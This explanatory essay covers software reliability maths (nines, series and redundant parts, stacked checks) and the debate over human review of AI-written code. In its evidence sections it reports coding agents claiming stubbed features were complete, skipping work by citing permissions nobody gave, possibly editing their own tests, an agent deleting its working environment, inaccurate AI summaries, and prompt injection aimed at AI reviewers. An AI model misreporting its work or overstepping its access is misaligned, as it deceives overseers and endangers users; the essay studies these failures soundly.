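# Reliability targets in software and how much human review they require

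## Nines, failure rates and how they combine

A reliability target sets how often a piece of software may fail. Engineers usually write it as a percentage of success and count the nines, so 99.9% is "three nines" and 99.99% is "four nines". Targets vary widely with the job. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Google engineers Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) report that most of the company's services aim for four nines. They argue that users could not notice anything better, because their own laptops, home networks and internet providers fail more often than that. They make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers. Software on which lives depend is usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours, according to Butler and Finelli of NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of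 Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Teams try to meet a reliability target partly by checking each change before it ships. A change is one proposed addition or edit to a codebase, often called a pull request. The checks include automated tests, code scanners and human review, in which a person reads and approves the change. AI systems can write changes much faster than people can read them, so human review has become the slow step. Whether a target requires it depends on how often changes contain mistakes, what share of those mistakes each check catches, and how many the target allows through.

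### Faults, failures and nines

A fault is a mistake in the code, whether or not it has caused harm. A failure occurs when the running software does the wrong thing. This distinction is standard in computer engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues add an intermediate step, the error, which is a wrong internal state caused by a fault. The error may or may not reach the outside as a failure. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error. For example, a billing program that mishandles 29 February always contains the fault but fails only on that day, once every four years.

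Under their definition, a service also fails if it meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. Comparing code against the specification cannot catch this mistake. Neither can a test with a bad oracle, which is whatever decides if the program's output is correct.

A nine is a unit of reliability. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure probability:

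nines = −log₁₀(failure probability)

A failure probability of 0.001 is therefore three nines. The number of nines can be fractional, so 99.5% reliability is 2.3 nines. Some engineers count the leading nines instead. Bottomley (2004), writing about clusters of servers, puts an availability of 0.99987 in "class 3", although the logarithm gives almost 3.9 nines. The logarithm is more useful here because it turns multiplication of failure probabilities into addition of nines.

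Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works. Each extra nine divides the permitted failure by ten:

| Availability | Nines | Failures per million requests | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 5.3 minutes |

The downtime column follows Google's *Availability Table*, which assumes no planned downtime. The two right-hand columns measure different things, and a service can do well on one and badly on the other. An hour-long outage at four in the morning counts as a full hour of downtime but may affect very few requests. Google mostly counts requests. Its *Embracing Risk* explains that a service spread around the world is nearly always up somewhere, so uptime means little. When requests are counted, a system that handles 2.5 million a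 day can fail 250 of them and still meet a four-nines target.

When the measure is time, availability depends on how often the service breaks and how long each repair takes. With MTTF for the mean time to failure and MTTR for the mean time to repair, the formula Treynor and colleagues give is

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A service that breaks once a year for 52 minutes and one that breaks every week for one minute both have about four nines of availability. A ten-day computation that cannot survive an interruption would nearly always finish on the first service but never on the second. Avižienis and colleagues use "availability" for readiness to give correct service and "reliability" for continuity of correct service. Everyday usage is looser, which causes problems with these and other terms.

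### The writer, the program and the service

Reliability can describe an AI coding system, the program it wrote or the website that runs the program. Each is measured in its own unit, so their percentages cannot be compared.

The natural measure of reliability for the process that writes the code, human or machine, is the fault rate as written, which is the share of changes that contain a fault before any check. A coding system with a fault rate as written of 5% operates at 1.3 nines. This figure is not comparable to a website's four nines, because the 5% is a share of changes and the website's 0.01% failure rate is a share of requests.

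For the shipped program the unit is the input. A program doesn't wear out, and in one sense probability has no business here at all: as Butler and Finelli point out, software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. It fails at random only because the world feeds it inputs at random, and some of those inputs hit a fault. If each input causes a failure with constant probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

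1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for small p is very close to 1 − e^(−np). Suppose a program fails on one input in a million and receives ten inputs a second. Its chance of failing at some point in an hour is about 3.5%, and in a day about 58%. So the same program has six nines per input and roughly a quarter of a nine per day. A figure for program reliability without its unit of exposure is close to meaningless.

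The number of faults in a program also doesn't determine how often it fails. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed faults from a program one at a time and recorded the failure probability per input after each removal. The program failed on 98% of inputs with one fault removed, 11% with two, 0.26% with three and 0.21% with four. The third repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about 41 and the fourth by only about a fifth, though each removed one fault.

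The running service consists of the program, the machines and network it runs on, the other services it calls, and the people and tools that repair it. Its reliability is measured by request or by minute. Suppose traffic is even through a 30-day month, and one faulty change ships and stays live for two hours before somebody withdraws it. If the change breaks every request while it is live, it alone limits the service to about 2.6 nines for that month. If it breaks one request in a hundred, the limit is about 4.6 nines, even though the number of faults shipped is the same. Code review affects how many faults ship, but availability also depends on how much each fault breaks and how quickly the team can undo it.

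### Parts in series

Most systems need several parts to work at once. Engineers say that such parts are in series, after the electrical circuit in which one broken component stops the current. According to the foreword of the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the formula for them came out of the German V-1 missile programme in the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka proposed it there, though it often carries the name of his colleague Robert Lusser. If each of n parts works with probability p, and the parts fail independently, all of them work with probability

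pⁿ

A system's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities, even when those differ, so a system with many parts can be much less reliable than any one of them. If a hundred parts each work 99% of the time, the system works 37% of the time. With parts that work 99.9% of the time, the system reaches 90%, and with 99.99% it reaches 99%.

When failures are rare there is a handier form. Two parts with failure probabilities q₁ and q₂ both work with probability

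(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) = 1 − q₁ − q₂ + q₁q₂

If each q is 0.001, the last term is one in a million, which is negligible, so the failure probability is about q₁ + q₂. With n similar parts, it is about nq, as long as nq is small. A system of n parts with k nines each therefore has about k − log₁₀(n) nines, so it loses one nine with ten parts and two with a hundred.

The addition is exact for hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment or step, given no failure so far. *Assessing Product Reliability*, the reliability handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states this rule for series systems. It holds whatever the pattern of each part's failures over time, provided that the parts fail independently and the first failure brings the system down. Independence matters less when adding probabilities, because the chance that at least one part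 fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related. The sum may therefore overstate the risk, but it can't understate it.

Google's "rule of the extra 9" applies the series rule to online services. A critical dependency is another service whose failure causes yours to fail, such as the database behind a shop. Treynor and colleagues advise that every critical dependency should offer one more nine than the service relying on it. For example, a service with a four-nines target may be down for 53 minutes a year. If it has five critical dependencies at five nines each, each may be down for 0.001% of the year. Together they account for about 26 minutes, which leaves half the allowance for the service's own failures. If the dependencies offered only four nines each, they would account for about 263 minutes, five times the allowance.

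The engineers arrive at one extra nine by assuming that a team gives half of its allowance to its own faults and half to its dependencies, and that a typical service has five to ten dependencies. Each dependency may then fail between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the service does. That is 1 to 1.3 extra nines, which they round to one. They add that the calculation depends on the number of distinct critical dependencies, wherever they sit in the hierarchy, so the dependencies of dependencies do not need two extra nines, or the next layer three. A database that four other services rely on still counts once, because each time it fails, the service that depends on them all goes down once, however many of the four fail with it.

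The second half of their example concerns the people who respond to outages, who work under a time limit that people reviewing code before release don't have. They expect one full outage a year and three outages that each affect a fifth of the system, equivalent to 1.6 full outages. Dividing the remaining 27 minutes by 1.6 gives 17 minutes for each. Detecting the problem takes two minutes and getting an engineer to look at it takes five, which leaves ten for the repair. This is why they want automatic rollback and regard a repair plan that waits for a human as a risk to any tight target.

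Multiplying the availabilities of dependencies gives only a rough prediction of a system's availability. *Availability with dependencies*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses the same formula to calculate the highest availability a system can theoretically reach, but warns that the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. A system with two or three dependencies, each with a promised availability of 99.99%, can reach 99.99% itself because suppliers usually build a margin into their commitments and often exceed them.

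### Redundant parts

The opposite arrangement is redundancy, where the system keeps working as long as any one of its parts does. Now every part has to fail before the system does. If two parts fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both fail with probability q₁q₂, and for m parts with the same failure probability the result is

qᵐ

When copies of a system fail independently, the probability that all of them fail at once is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so their nines add. Treynor and colleagues give the example of three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time. In theory, all three are unavailable at once with probability 0.001³, which gives nine nines of availability. But they note that real copies never fail completely independently, so the true figure will be much better than three nines but nowhere close to nine.

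Voting is a weaker form of redundancy. Three versions of a program compute the same answer and the system takes the majority, so it fails if any two versions are wrong together. If each version fails with probability q, the three possible pairs give a system failure probability of about 3q². Butler and Finelli take q as one in a million per execution and get three in a trillion, or 11.5 nines from versions that have six each. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in a hundred million hours. The gain depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Without that assumption, they calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

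### An accounting rule for checks

Checks on code behave like redundant parts. A fault reaches users only if every check misses it, just as data become unavailable only if every copy does.

Call the fault rate as written f. The first check has a detection rate d₁, meaning that it catches that share of the faults reaching it. A share f × (1 − d₁) of the changes then goes on to the second check with a fault still inside. The second check catches a share d₂ of those and misses the rest, and so on down the line. What comes out at the end is the escape rate, the share of changes that ship with a fault after all checks:

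escape rate = f × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ)

Taking −log₁₀ of both sides turns this into a sum. The code starts with −log₁₀(f) nines, and each check adds −log₁₀(1 − d). A check that catches half the faults adds 0.3 nines, one that catches 80% adds 0.7, one that catches 90% adds one, and one that catches 99% adds two. Improving a check from 90% to 95% adds the same 0.3 nines as introducing a new check that catches half the faults that reach it, because either change halves the faults that get through.

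Rules of this shape have a long history in software engineering. COQUALMO, a quality model that Sunita Chulani and Barry Boehm published in 1999, treats faults as water that enters a tank through some pipes and drains out through others. *A COQUALMO-based Case Study and Derived Decision Support Scheme*, by Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, gives the model's formula. The number of faults remaining is the number introduced, times a calibration constant, times (1 − removal fraction) for each of three techniques: automated analysis of the source code, peer review, and testing by running the program. They used the formula to advise managers on which technique to improve first. This required no data on how many faults a project had, because when only one technique improves, everything else in the formula cancels out of the before-and-after ratio. By the model's figures for coding faults, raising testing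 from its second-highest maturity grade to its highest removes 45% of the faults that would have remained (0.26 of a nine), and the same step for peer review removes 37% (0.20).

Those percentages are estimates that a panel of experts gave in two rounds, not measurements, and they predate AI-written code by decades. So although COQUALMO is a good precedent for the form of the rule, its percentages are a poor guide to the numbers to use in it.

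The software measurement specialist Capers Jones uses a coarser measure that covers all the checks at once. He calls it defect removal efficiency, the percentage of faults that a team finds and removes before delivery. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) put the American average at about 85% and the best projects above 99%, which means that the average team's checks added about 0.8 nines and the best teams' checks added more than two. He also held that testing alone could not achieve high levels, and that to get past 95% a team needed both static analysis (automated examination of source code without running it) and inspections before testing. Defect removal efficiency counts faults and the escape rate counts changes, so the two agree only if each faulty change contains a single fault.

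The accounting rule's multiplication is true by definition, without assuming independence, as long as each detection rate refers to the faults that actually reach that check. Independence becomes an assumption when someone measures a check by itself, on a fresh sample of faults, and then uses that rate for a check that comes second or third in the sequence. The faults that reach a later check are the ones earlier checks missed, so using the standalone rate assumes that a miss by one check does not make a miss by the next more likely.

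### A team that ships 1,000 changes a month

A hypothetical team's AI systems write 1,000 changes a month, of which 5% are faulty as written. Automated checks catch 90% of the faults. The team repairs and ships the changes that the checks catch, so the total shipped stays at 1,000. Its target is an escape rate of 0.1%, or one faulty change shipped a month.

| Stage | Faulty changes | Share of all changes | Nines |
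|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 50 | 5% | 1.3 |
| After automated checks | 5 | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| Target | 1 | 0.1% | 3.0 |

Five faults remain, but the target allows only one. To meet it, a human reviewer would have to catch four of the five, a detection rate of 80%, which supplies the missing 0.7 of a nine. The reviewer would have to find them among 1,000 changes that all passed the automated checks, with one faulty change for every 199 sound ones.

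More generally, if the automated checks have a combined detection rate a and the target escape rate is t, the reviewer must catch at least

1 − t / (f × (1 − a))

of the faults that arrive. If this comes out at zero or below, the target doesn't call for a reviewer at all.

The share of faults the reviewer must catch is quite sensitive to the coding system's fault rate, the automated checks and the reliability target. If the fault rate before any checks fell from 5% to 1%, the automated checks alone would bring the team to its target. They would also be enough at the original 5% if they caught 98% of faults instead of 90%. If they caught only 80%, ten faults would remain and the reviewer would need to find nine of them. If the team wanted four nines instead of three, with everything else as in the table, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the faults that remained after the checks.

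The target is also less strict than "three nines" may sound. By the series rule, the chance that all 1,000 changes in a month ship without a fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a team exactly on target should expect to ship at least one faulty change in nearly two months out of three. Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee three nines of availability, because a shipped fault may break every request or hardly any. Many companies manage availability separately with an error budget, the amount of failure a target permits over a period, which a team may use to ship changes.

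The calculation assumes that the rates are constant, so a one-line fix is as likely to be faulty when written as a redesign of the payment system, and the reviewer catches the same share of faults in the thousandth change of the month as in the first. It also assumes that each faulty change contains one fault and that repairing it introduces no others. It treats the checks as independent, so a reviewer who finds 80% of faults in general also finds 80% of the five that the automated checks missed. Finally, it counts all faults equally, whether they misspell a button label or delete customers' records.

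## The case for a person reviewing every change that ships

In the example of the team that ships 1,000 changes a month, the automated checks fell short of three nines, so a person had to find four of the five remaining faults. People who want a human to approve every change believe that most serious software is in this position and will stay there for years. They think AI systems quickly become mostly right but take much longer to become right enough, and that a mistake made in the meantime can be ruinous. They base much of their argument on self-driving cars.

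### The march of nines

In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, objected that it wasn't finished. Around 2014, a friend had taken him for a perfect ride through Palo Alto in an early Waymo, and he had thought the product was close. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

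He thinks production software resembles driving because failure in either can do so much harm. Bad driving can injure someone, and a bad software change can open a security hole that leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. In software, he says, "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be". He exempts vibe coding, his term for a casual style of AI-assisted programming.

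Karpathy concluded that people should be careful, which is weaker than a rule that a person must read every change. The case for that rule also depends on AI-written code still being less reliable than its users need, and on human reviewers being able to make it reliable enough.

His claim is easy to write as a formula. If each nine takes a fixed amount of work c, and the failure probability starts at q₀, then after an amount of work W

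failure probability = q₀ × 10^(−W/c)

The number of nines therefore rises linearly with work, and going from n nines to T nines takes c × (T − n) of work, where c is the work each nine takes. If Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, each took 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, a product with one nine would need 5 to 7.5 years to reach four, and 8 to 12.5 years to reach six. A product that works 99% of the time and needs five nines has three-fifths of the work left.

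The rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is fairly optimistic for a law of this kind. If each nine took twice as much work as the one before, five nines would take 31 units of work instead of five, and the demonstration would be 3% of the job instead of 20%. The rule also sets the amount of work per nine but not how long it takes, so a team that works twice as fast, perhaps because AI agents do much of the work, needs half the time. Karpathy was giving an impression from experience and had no measured curve. He wasn't sure whether the number of nines at Tesla was two or three.

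Patel objected that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to deploy. But an agent writes code constantly, so it does seven years' worth of work in far less time. For the team with 1,000 changes a month, one disastrous change in seven years is one in 84,000, or 4.9 nines of reliability.

The other objection was that self-driving engineers spent much of their decade on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Deploying AI in a new field might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy questioned how much of this ability comes without further work, since language models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software can spread much faster than hardware.

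Self-driving deployments have grown since the interview, in which Karpathy called them "pretty minimal". Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, an improvement of about three-quarters of a nine. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. So Waymo has passed the human standard on injuries but is still fixing failures in rare situations some twelve years after Karpathy's perfect ride, roughly as he would have predicted.

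He also warned that an empty driver's seat can be misleading because remote staff help the cars, saying "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted he didn't know the specifics at Waymo. If he is right, the comparison supports keeping people involved, but someone who helps a car out of trouble is more like an on-call engineer than a reviewer who approves each change in advance.

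In a later interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, Karpathy said he had "never felt more behind as a programmer" and that tasks improve fastest when their results can be checked reliably, according to Dubach's summary in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Neither remark contradicts his earlier point about the march of nines. But the second suggests that c is smaller for work a machine can check, which includes a good deal of programming.

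### Why later nines may cost more than early ones

The least supported part of the claim is that each additional nine takes the same amount of work, and classic data on software faults suggest that the amount may rise. Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often individual faults in nine of the company's products caused failures (*Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, 1984). Most faults hardly ever did. The first two columns below give his estimates for one product. The third is calculated from them, since a fault that is triggered ten times as often causes ten times as many failures.

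| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 43% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 13% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 10% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 2% |
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 1% |

In IBM's software, fewer than one fault in fifty caused about two-thirds of the failures, while a third of the faults would each cause a failure at a given installation only once in 5,000 years. IBM knew about those rare faults only because it had so many customers.

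Suppose engineers could repair the most troublesome faults first. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten would mean repairing about 12% of the faults. The next factor of ten would take another 48%, four times as many repairs. A third would take only 35% more, because only about 40% of the faults would remain, but those faults stay dormant for thousands of years, and finding them by running the program takes correspondingly longer. Adams could count only faults that somebody had already encountered, so there are probably more of these rare faults than the table shows.

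Human review has one advantage over testing in finding rare faults. A tester has to try the input that triggers the fault, but a reviewer can notice from the code that a billing program mishandles 29 February, however rarely that code runs. Any check that works from the source code shares this advantage, including review by an AI.

Adams's figures also show why many teams can tolerate most of their faults. If the target is a failure rate, and no single failure is a catastrophe, the last third of the faults barely matters. The growing effort needed for each gain in reliability is a problem mainly for people who need the later nines of reliability, who are the people Karpathy had in mind.

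### How often AI-written code is wrong

AI systems write better code than they did a year ago, so older measurements are of little use here. Two measurements from 2026 give some idea of current performance, but they support different conclusions.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines the full history of a working tool that Anthropic's Claude models wrote over several weeks. The tool has 21,000 lines of Python, a test suite of about the same length, and no human-written code. Most studies of AI-written code start from the code committed to the project's history, so they miss mistakes that the AI made and fixed before committing. Leith instead searched the session transcripts for cases where a test failed, the AI edited something, and the test then passed. In some of these cases, the AI had deliberately broken its own code to check whether the tests would fail. An AI model separated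 those from the real errors, and a person checked every case it had classed as an error.

The AI wrote code on 105 occasions, and 15 of them (14.3%) involved a real error. Eight of the errors were in the tests, and three were failures to update old tests after a correct change. Only four (3.8% of the occasions) were in the code that does the tool's work. Treating 3.8% as the fault rate of the code as written gives a reliability of 96.2%, or 1.4 nines.

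With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around 3.8% runs from about 1.5% to 9.4%. The hypothetical team's reviewer would have to catch a third of the remaining faults at the low end and nearly nine-tenths at the high end. Leith's figure is also a minimum, since it counts only errors that the AI's own tests exposed and omits the faults they missed, which are the only ones a human reviewer would have had to find. The estimate comes from a single project, with no comparable figure for human programmers.

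Leith also checked what the AI told its user. About 94% of its simple factual statements about the code were accurate, but only 89% of its diagnoses of what caused a problem were. Between a fifth and a quarter of its replies contained at least one inaccuracy. Reviewers who rely on the AI's own summary to approve a change also rely on any errors in it.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found evidence against mandatory review. Claude agents rebuilt ten standard Linux utilities in C from the manuals, without access to the originals. The researchers then fuzzed both versions, feeding them random or mutated input and counting the distinct faults that made them crash or hang. The human-written versions had 19 such faults and the AI-written ones had five, three of which came from older libraries that both versions use.

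However, these were finished programs that the agents had reworked many times. One set of agents derived tests from the manual, others designed and wrote the program, and others audited it for missing features and security holes and sent it back for repair. A person settled the ambiguities. The comparison therefore measures programs that had already been through many checks, and it can't be used as the fault rate of code as first written. Fuzzing also detects only crashes and hangs, so a program that does the wrong thing without crashing or hanging passes.

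The problems during development are better evidence for human involvement. The agents' version of `less`, a program for paging through text, accepted eleven command-line options but ignored them. This went undetected through four rounds of audit and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' version of `make`, which builds software from source code, passed all of the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The agents also reported features as complete when they were stubs, and skipped others by citing permissions that nobody had given. Shafique and colleagues concluded that verification, rather than writing code, now limits large projects of this kind, and that the work needs careful human supervision.

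Press reports add some weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the evaluation organisation METR found human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test, and that CodeRabbit counted 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored pull requests as in human ones. However, CodeRabbit sells code review, an "issue" is not necessarily a fault, and reviewers may reject code that works.

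### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, and the company's response became the standard example of a large company bringing back human review. Amazon and the press disagree about much of what happened.

Figures have been published for two of Amazon's outages. According to NDTV, which was relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, the one on 2 March showed shoppers the wrong delivery times and caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI tool Q contributed to it. In the 5 March outage, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, about 98% of the combined loss. The documents say that someone had deployed a change to the live site without following the formal documentation and approval process.

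A briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that the note introduced a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note.

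Amazon rejected most of this in a public correction. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI were false. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than they should have.

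If the internal documents are genuine, Amazon did tighten some of its controls. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. The reset required two people to review an engineer's work before any change, along with more documentation and stricter automated checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". NDTV's account and Amazon's denial may both be accurate, because the rule covered every change to those systems and was not specific to AI. The reset applied only to critical systems, not to everything the company ships.

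An earlier dispute of the same kind involved AWS. In December 2025 its engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool change a cost calculator for customers, and the tool deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption. Amazon, as quoted by GeekWire, blamed a misconfigured role (wrongly set access permissions) and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

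These incidents are weak evidence about AI-written code. Nobody has published the number of AI-assisted changes that Amazon shipped without trouble, so a fault rate can't be calculated, and Amazon says the fault in March was in advice, not code. The incidents are better evidence for enforcing approval, because by far the most expensive outage followed a change that had skipped it, although nobody can know whether an approver would have seen the problem.

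### Whether a reviewer can supply the missing nine

Critics of mandatory review can accept nearly everything above and still reject the conclusion. The march of nines describes how much reliability a product lacks, but it doesn't establish that having a person read each change will provide it.

If the hypothetical team had Leith's fault rate of 3.8% before any checks and a target of four nines, the reviewer would have to catch 97% of the faults that got through the automated checks. A reviewer who caught half of them would leave the team at 2.7 nines. The case for review therefore depends on the share of faults that reviewers catch, which has to be measured by experiment.

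People had written, released and maintained the original Linux utilities for years, but fuzzing still found 19 failures in them. One was a crash in a shared library that Miller had helped report in 2022 and that was still there in 2026. The researchers found the gaps in the AI-written `make` by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, not by reading the code line by line. Human judgement mattered a great deal in choosing this harder test. The researchers then spent about another week with the agents on repairs.

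Automated tools are also being developed to meet the highest reliability targets. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents an AWS technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish what a program can and cannot do. The technique is meant to find "one-in-a-million bugs" that the most advanced AI models miss. Faults that rare belong at the bottom of Adams's table, where a human reviewer would have to be most reliable.

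## The case for ending mandatory human review

Critics of mandatory review accept that AI systems write faulty code. They doubt that having a person read every change is a good way to find the faults, and they think more automated checks would find them better for less money. Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm makes the fullest case in *The End of Code Review* (2026). He believes he is the first to argue that coding agents should completely replace mandatory human review.

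Monperrus proposes that agents approve most changes, including ordinary features, bug fixes and updates to outside libraries. People would still approve high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. They would also step in when an agent reported that it was unsure, or when a change depended on requirements that no agent could access. Monperrus synthesises earlier studies and reports no new experiment, so his case is only as strong as those studies.

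### Monperrus's premises

Drawing on research at Microsoft, Monperrus lists four purposes of code review: finding faults, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes to the code. He argues that agents can serve all of them at lower cost. The best agents resolve more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real issues in open-source projects, and he cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people. A human reviewer usually sees only the lines that changed, while an agent can also read the whole file, its history and the test suite, then write a fix and run the tests.

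This evidence is somewhat indirect. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a problem that has already been described, but a reviewer has to find problems without a description. The review studies date from 2022 and 2023, so they probably understate what agents can do now. Monperrus uses them to compare the quality of review comments and doesn't cite a detection rate from them. He makes no separate argument about team awareness, but he concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations people learn from, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

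Monperrus also argues that requiring human approval of agent-written code gives little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle mistake. The reviewer approves them because they look right, the tests pass and real scrutiny is exhausting. He says review used to provide an independent check but no longer does when an agent writes the code. That seems wrong, since a person is at least as independent of an AI author as of a colleague. His better point is that the mistakes are hard to see by reading, but even then the remedy may be to show reviewers more. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed to judge the change.

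The argument about pace is easier to accept. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but agents now write code faster than seniors can read it. Monperrus expects the review queue to grow until reviewers hurry and approval becomes a formality, and the team loses both the speed of AI and the benefit of review. Osmani draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that review is now the most valuable skill in software.

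Finally, Monperrus claims that for routine changes, the benefits of mandatory review no longer justify the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change can wait more than a day for a response. As agents catch more faults, fewer remain for a person to find, but reading the code takes as long as before. He does not quantify the benefit, so his conclusion is a judgement.

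He answers several objections himself. An unsure agent may silently approve code when a person would usually admit to being unsure, so he wants several agents to agree and wants their developers to train them to abstain when unsure. An agent may also miss the kinds of fault that it tends to write, so he recommends specialist security models. He has no such answer to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code. He admits that nobody has fully solved this, and human reviewers don't have this weakness.

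### What would replace the reviewer's nines

In terms of the accounting rule, Monperrus claims that stacked automated checks can supply the missing nines more cheaply than a person can. The hypothetical team could add more of these checks instead of a reviewer. The table gives the share, rounded up, of the faults reaching each added check that the check would have to catch.

| Target | Nines still missing | One more check | Two more checks | Three more checks |
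|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nines | 0.7 | 80% | 56% | 42% |
| Four nines | 1.7 | 98% | 86% | 73% |
| Five nines | 2.7 | 99.8% | 96% | 88% |

The best argument for ending mandatory human review is that several moderately good checks can replace one very good reviewer. A person probably could not catch 98% of the faults in code that has already passed every test, month after month. Three checks that each catch 73% would together catch the same share, and a team can run them on every change at any hour.

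They do have to be different, however, because three AI reviewers built on one model may well miss the same faults.

The rule also makes the claim about shrinking benefits more precise. A reviewer who catches half of the team's five remaining faults finds one for every 400 changes read. If the automated checks improved from 90% to 98%, the same reviewer would find one for every 2,000, so finding a fault would take five times as much reading, as Monperrus would predict. But in both cases the reviewer halves the escape rate, which adds 0.3 nines. Whether that gain justifies the reading depends on how much damage a fault would do, which is presumably why he keeps human review for high-risk changes.

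### Teams that ship code nobody has read

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many developers to write readable code, announced in a post on 23 July 2026 that he reads none of the code his agents write, because reading it would lose him the benefit of their speed. Seemann (2026) quotes the post in *Releasing AI-generated software*. Martin relies instead on what he calls "extreme constraints": unit tests, tests in Gherkin (a structured form of plain English), QA procedures, quality metrics, test coverage, mutation testing and "a plethora of others".

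Mutation testing checks a test suite by making small deliberate mistakes in the code and counting how many cause a test to fail. Coverage can't show this, because it measures only how much of the code the tests run, and a test can run a line without checking the result. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes a serious vulnerability in the Arkis financial protocol that coverage figures had not revealed and that could have let attackers drain funds. A mutation score in effect estimates the share of faults a test suite detects, but these faults are artificial and may be easier or harder to catch than the ones an agent makes.

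Martin also says he sees no reason to review an agent's code, since he doesn't review the binary that a compiler generates (quoted in Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow*, 2026). The history of compilers gives this comparison some support. After FORTRAN began generating machine code in the 1950s, checking every instruction became impractical, and engineers developed correctness proofs and standard test suites for compilers. Ferris and Bonilla recount this history in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) but warn against taking the comparison too far. Unlike a compiler, a coding agent has to guess what an incomplete request means, and it may edit its own tests.

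By August, Martin had softened his claim to "I barely look at the code", according to *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026). He now had agents diagnose problems in the running application, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit found. He advised people to read those audits very carefully, especially the parts about work the agent had not done. He estimated that he was five times as productive once he included the time spent checking, although agents do small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he can. In October, Seemann reported that Martin had "walked back on his harness use" (a harness is the tools and checks around an agent), but didn't explain what had changed. Martin gives figures for speed but none for the faults that get through.

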